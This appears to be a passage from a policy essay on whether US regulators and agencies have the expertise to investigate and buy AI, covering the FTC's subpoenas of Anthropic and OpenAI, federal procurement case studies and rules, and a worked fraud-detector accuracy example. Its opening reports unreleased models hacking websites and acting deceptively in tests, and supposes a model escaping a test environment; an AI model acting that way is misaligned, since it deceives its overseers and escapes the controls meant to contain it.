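The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI is now testing whether a regulator can judge advanced AI. The agency opened it in the summer of 2026, and it became public in September amid scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). A spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

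Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the demands went out on October 14 and ran to more than 50 pages each. They covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. They followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests.

Suppose a company advertised its safeguards as strong while one of its models was breaking out of a test environment. The FTC would need to establish what the model did, whether the safeguards were reasonable, and whether the advertising misled anyone. Lawyers can handle the advertising, but for the first two questions the agency needs people who can read the logs, notice what is missing from them, and say what a competent developer would have done. Whether an incident involving an unreleased model harmed or deceived consumers would still be largely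 a legal question.

It is unclear how well the FTC is equipped for this. Its fiscal 2025 budget request included more staff for the Office of Technology and less reliance on outside consultants, according to the Future of Life Institute. Nguyen has since left. In March 2025 the agency named Jake Denton chief technology officer. Axios' *Tech policy job news* (2025) described him as a 2021 graduate who had been a research associate at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. His background is more in policy than engineering, but that reveals little about the staff under him. *Mark Gray Resigns as FTC CIO* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the FTC's chief information officer, who ran its internal computer systems, had also left by July 2026 without an announced replacement. There appears to be no recent public count of the agency's technologists, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has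 enough to assess what Anthropic and OpenAI hand over.

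## Would in-house expertise help governments buy AI?

Pham has said little in public about procurement, and she does not appear to have published any detailed advice on buying AI. In November 2018, a few months after leaving USDS, she spoke at Harvard with Alvand Salehi, another technologist with government experience. The Berkman Klein Center's *The State of Government Technology* (2018) lists procurement among their topics, but its summary does not record what either recommended. She also included procurement in the list of skills she gave Moynihan for a small government team. She and Tavoulareas added that USDS had used technology to get at "procurement and hiring issues."

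These remarks don't amount to a position on buying AI, so the evidence on whether her general argument applies to it has to come from others. The question matters because commercial vendors supplied more than half of the AI the federal government was using in 2023, according to NAIAC's *AI's Procurement Challenge* (2023), and federal spending on AI contracts reached an estimated $3.3 billion in 2022.

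NAIAC published that recommendation in October 2023. The document does not name Pham, who had probably left the committee for Workday by then. The committee blamed purchasing rules written without AI in mind and a shortage of officials who could describe what they needed or spot a misleading claim. It suggested testing products where the agency would use them. It also suggested borrowing technologists through fellowships or from 18F, a digital team inside the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that does much of the government's buying. Finally, it wanted agencies to include AI purchasing in their plans for presidential transitions, so that knowledge would not be lost when staff changed.

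### Deciding what to buy

A purchase should begin with a description of the problem. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) provides the fullest evidence on how agencies manage this. It examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and the 44 associated contracts and agreements. The sample was not representative, but officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, said they had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers.

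One of the 13 was Maven, a Department of Defense program that searches imagery for potential targets. The department first paid for it without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials then found they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries they needed, and are now adding performance requirements to later contracts. An expert involved from the start might have asked what share of targets the software had to find and how many false alarms analysts could tolerate.

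USDS handled this stage with discovery sprints, which its procurement specialists sometimes joined. The U.S. DOGE Service's *How we work* says these specialists are good at market intelligence, new ways of evaluating bids, and contracts that "focus on results over requirements." Under such a contract, an agency might ask for claims to be paid within ten days and let bidders propose how. A bidder offering a simpler form or a better database could then compete with one selling AI.

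Agencies do not always check whether an AI product improves on their existing tools before they buy it. The VA bought a program that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, then dropped it in January 2023, before putting it into regular use, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. An in-house expert might have predicted this, though sometimes only a trial can show whether a tool is worth the cost. At GSA, the vendor of some building maintenance software added a chatbot the agency had never asked for. Vendors have little reason to say that a product doesn't need AI, so someone in government has to be willing to say it.

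### Writing the contract

Lawyers and contracting officers can write the terms, but they need someone to tell them what the agency will later want from the system. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model that assessed disaster damage from aerial images, but could not share the results with other federal and state agencies because it had not secured the necessary data rights. FEMA also used an existing contract to meet its deadlines for a tool that helped communities plan for disasters, and then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

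Experts can also help with price. The Army turned down one proposal for targeting software on a new combat vehicle. It would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in licensing fees alone. Officials on another Army project told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the computing power needed to run it. GSA expected most federal employees to use its chatbot service, USAi, only lightly, so it chose to pay by use.

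USDS's habit of buying software in smaller pieces would help here too, since an agency can leave a small contract more easily. Maven's officials eventually did something similar, giving several vendors small contracts and testing their products before committing to larger contracts.

### Testing the vendor's claims

Suppose, as an invented example, that a vendor offers a benefits agency a fraud detector with 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent claims that the program flags, and specificity is the share of honest claims that it leaves alone. The agency runs it on 100,000 claims, of which 1 percent, or 1,000, are fraudulent. The program correctly flags 950 of those. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 99,000 honest claims, which comes to 4,950. The share of flags that are right is therefore:

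950 / (950 + 4,950) ≈ 16 percent

The vendor could truthfully call this program 95 percent accurate, because it classifies 95 percent of claims correctly. A program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate. The vendor's demonstration could also mislead by making the program look excellent. If the demonstration used 1,000 fraudulent claims and 1,000 honest ones, the program would produce 950 correct flags and only 50 false ones.

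The agency might still want to buy it. If staff review every flag before acting, they can find nearly all the fraud by reading 5,900 claims instead of 100,000. But if the agency stops payment automatically, 4,950 honest people lose money they are owed. The arithmetic takes only basic statistics, so the analyst who does it doesn't have to be an AI specialist. But the analyst needs program staff to estimate the fraud rate and explain what happens to flagged claimants, which is the mix of skills Pham recommends.

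In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) studied whether a list of questions could guide officials through an AI purchase. They examined Canada's rules on automated decisions and a World Economic Forum checklist that governments can adapt, and spoke to officials who had seen such checklists used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They also asked a Harvard research lab to look for ways a vendor could follow the wording of the Forum's checklist while defeating its purpose.

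The lab found many loopholes, mostly by reading the requirements narrowly. A vendor could say that its model for scoring the severity of a cancer was too complex to explain, even if a simpler model might work as well. A vendor selling software that prioritizes people for vaccination could list the age, sex and race of the patients in its data but omit how many had weak immune systems or were frontline workers. A procurement officer without technical training might accept either answer.

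Even an honest answer about a program's error rate can mislead. A program that predicts reoffending may be wrong equally often for Black and white defendants, but err by rating Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. Zick and colleagues concluded that the technical parts of these checklists need an AI expert, much as a preflight checklist needs a pilot.

That conclusion is plausible, but the study is fairly limited evidence for it. The paper omits the number of officials who took part and includes no comparison of purchases made with and without experts. The lab's exercise shows how a clever vendor could get past a checklist, but it did not measure how often vendors try. The VA's experience adds some support. Officials buying a system to help decide veterans' claims told GAO that they struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise.

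### Monitoring the system in use

An AI system can get worse even if nobody changes it. If doctors start screening younger patients for cancer, a model trained on scans of older people may make more mistakes. An expert can decide which such changes should trigger a new test. The expert can also check whether officials are reviewing the software's recommendations or just accepting them, since people tend to rely on them too much.

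Expertise helped FEMA's staff find a fault in the agency's damage model, but they kept no record of their warning, so other buyers could not learn from it. Staff noticed that the model had trouble telling different types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor, and FEMA renewed the contract for another year. FEMA had retired the system by February 2026.

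### The federal rules and who can apply them

The main federal rules on buying AI are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of OMB. They cover contracts from solicitations issued since the fall of 2025, and renewals of older contracts. They exclude national security systems and common commercial products, such as word processors, that include some AI.

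The memorandum's requirements roughly match the steps a careful buyer would take. Agencies must form a team with different kinds of expertise and test proposed systems as far as practicable before choosing one. Contracts must let the agency keep monitoring the system, make it easier to switch vendors, and bar the vendor from training commercial AI on nonpublic government data without the agency's consent. An agency that runs its own tests must use its own data, which should be hidden from the vendor and resemble real cases as closely as possible. Such tests would expose the weakness of the invented fraud detector, provided the agency had someone who could assemble the data.

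GSA has since added a standard clause to contracts for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, that handle government data. It took effect on October 19, 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking. Vendors must tell the agency within seven days about any material change that makes a model notably more biased, less safe or less reliable (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may run automated tests on the model and suspend its use at any time. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. People who had commented on earlier drafts were partly relieved, but some still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

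An agency gains little from a right to test AI if it has nobody to do the testing. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) compared agencies' plans for following OMB's companion rules on using AI. The Department of Homeland Security already had a central review structure, while a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., was still working out its procedures. The Biden administration had brought in at least 200 AI experts and supporting staff, but many were still on probation in 2025 and easy to dismiss. The Trump administration also cut whole digital teams that year, including 18F, one of the teams NAIAC had told agencies to turn to for help. Langevin concluded that it was now hard to tell how much AI expertise the government had left.

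Agencies were also learning little from one another. GAO reviewed AI purchases at four agencies and found that none systematically recorded lessons from them, although OMB wanted agencies to share such lessons. Officials said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

### What a skilled buyer cannot fix

Purchasing law can hinder even a skilled buyer. Leaders at the VA said that a contract under the standard rules could take two years to award, by which time the product might be out of date. An expert who notices a weakness in one bid may also struggle to ask about it, because agencies often put the same questions to every bidder. They do this partly because they misunderstand the rules and fear that a losing company will file a formal protest. Better training would help with the misunderstanding but would not remove the delays that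 the law requires.

Budgets and vendor secrecy also limit what in-house experts can do. An expert may identify the best system, but the agency may be unable to afford it, as the Army's licensing offer suggests. If a vendor withholds its training data or internal tests, the expert can still try the product but may never learn why it fails. Expertise is therefore most useful before the agency signs a contract, when the agency can still insist on access or choose another company.

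Some AI systems that governments use are never reviewed by an expert. Zick and colleagues describe a city that used cameras and AI to study parking in a neighborhood with a history of heavy policing. The pilot cost too little to trigger the full purchasing process. Elsewhere, an agency bought software for managing welfare cases without realizing that AI would decide the order in which staff saw the cases. In New Orleans, the public learned only in 2018 that the police had been using predictive software from Palantir. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, argue that the deeper problem was how the city adopted it.

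Building AI in-house would not necessarily solve this. Brazil's government develops most of the AI it uses internally, so checks that apply only to purchases don't cover it. In-house experts can also make mistakes, so Zick and colleagues want governments to publish enough about each system for outsiders to find faults the experts missed.

### Sharing experts between agencies

A town or small agency that buys one AI system every few years can hardly justify a permanent team to assess it. Kawakami, Holstein and Zhu argue in *A Federal Center of Excellence to Expand State and Local Government Capacity* (2025) that hiring new experts in every state and local agency would not be cost-effective. They propose a central group at GSA that would train existing staff and advise them on real purchases, including how to draft contracts and choose between bids. In Britain, Machirori and Studman's *Spending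 wisely* (2024) recommends a national taskforce on AI procurement for local government. The need is probably large, since state and local AI contracts "overwhelmingly lack provisions for transparency, fairness, and accountability," according to NASPO's *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026).

A central testing team would be compatible with Pham's argument, because its experts would still work for the government. USDS was a central team that lent people to agencies, and GSA already tests leading models for USAi to see whether new versions justify their often higher prices. One good test of a widely used model could save dozens of agencies from repeating the work. But a central team would know less about each agency's claimants and data, so the agency's own staff would still have to help design the tests.

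Agencies would also have to ask for help, and officials in governments with shared expert units told Zick and colleagues that getting them to do so was difficult. The units made a point of being approachable, which was manageable while governments bought only a few AI systems a year, but they would need many more people as purchases increased. Each agency would still need someone who could recognize when to call them. One official in charge of AI procurement said agencies most often asked whether their system was risky enough to need a review.
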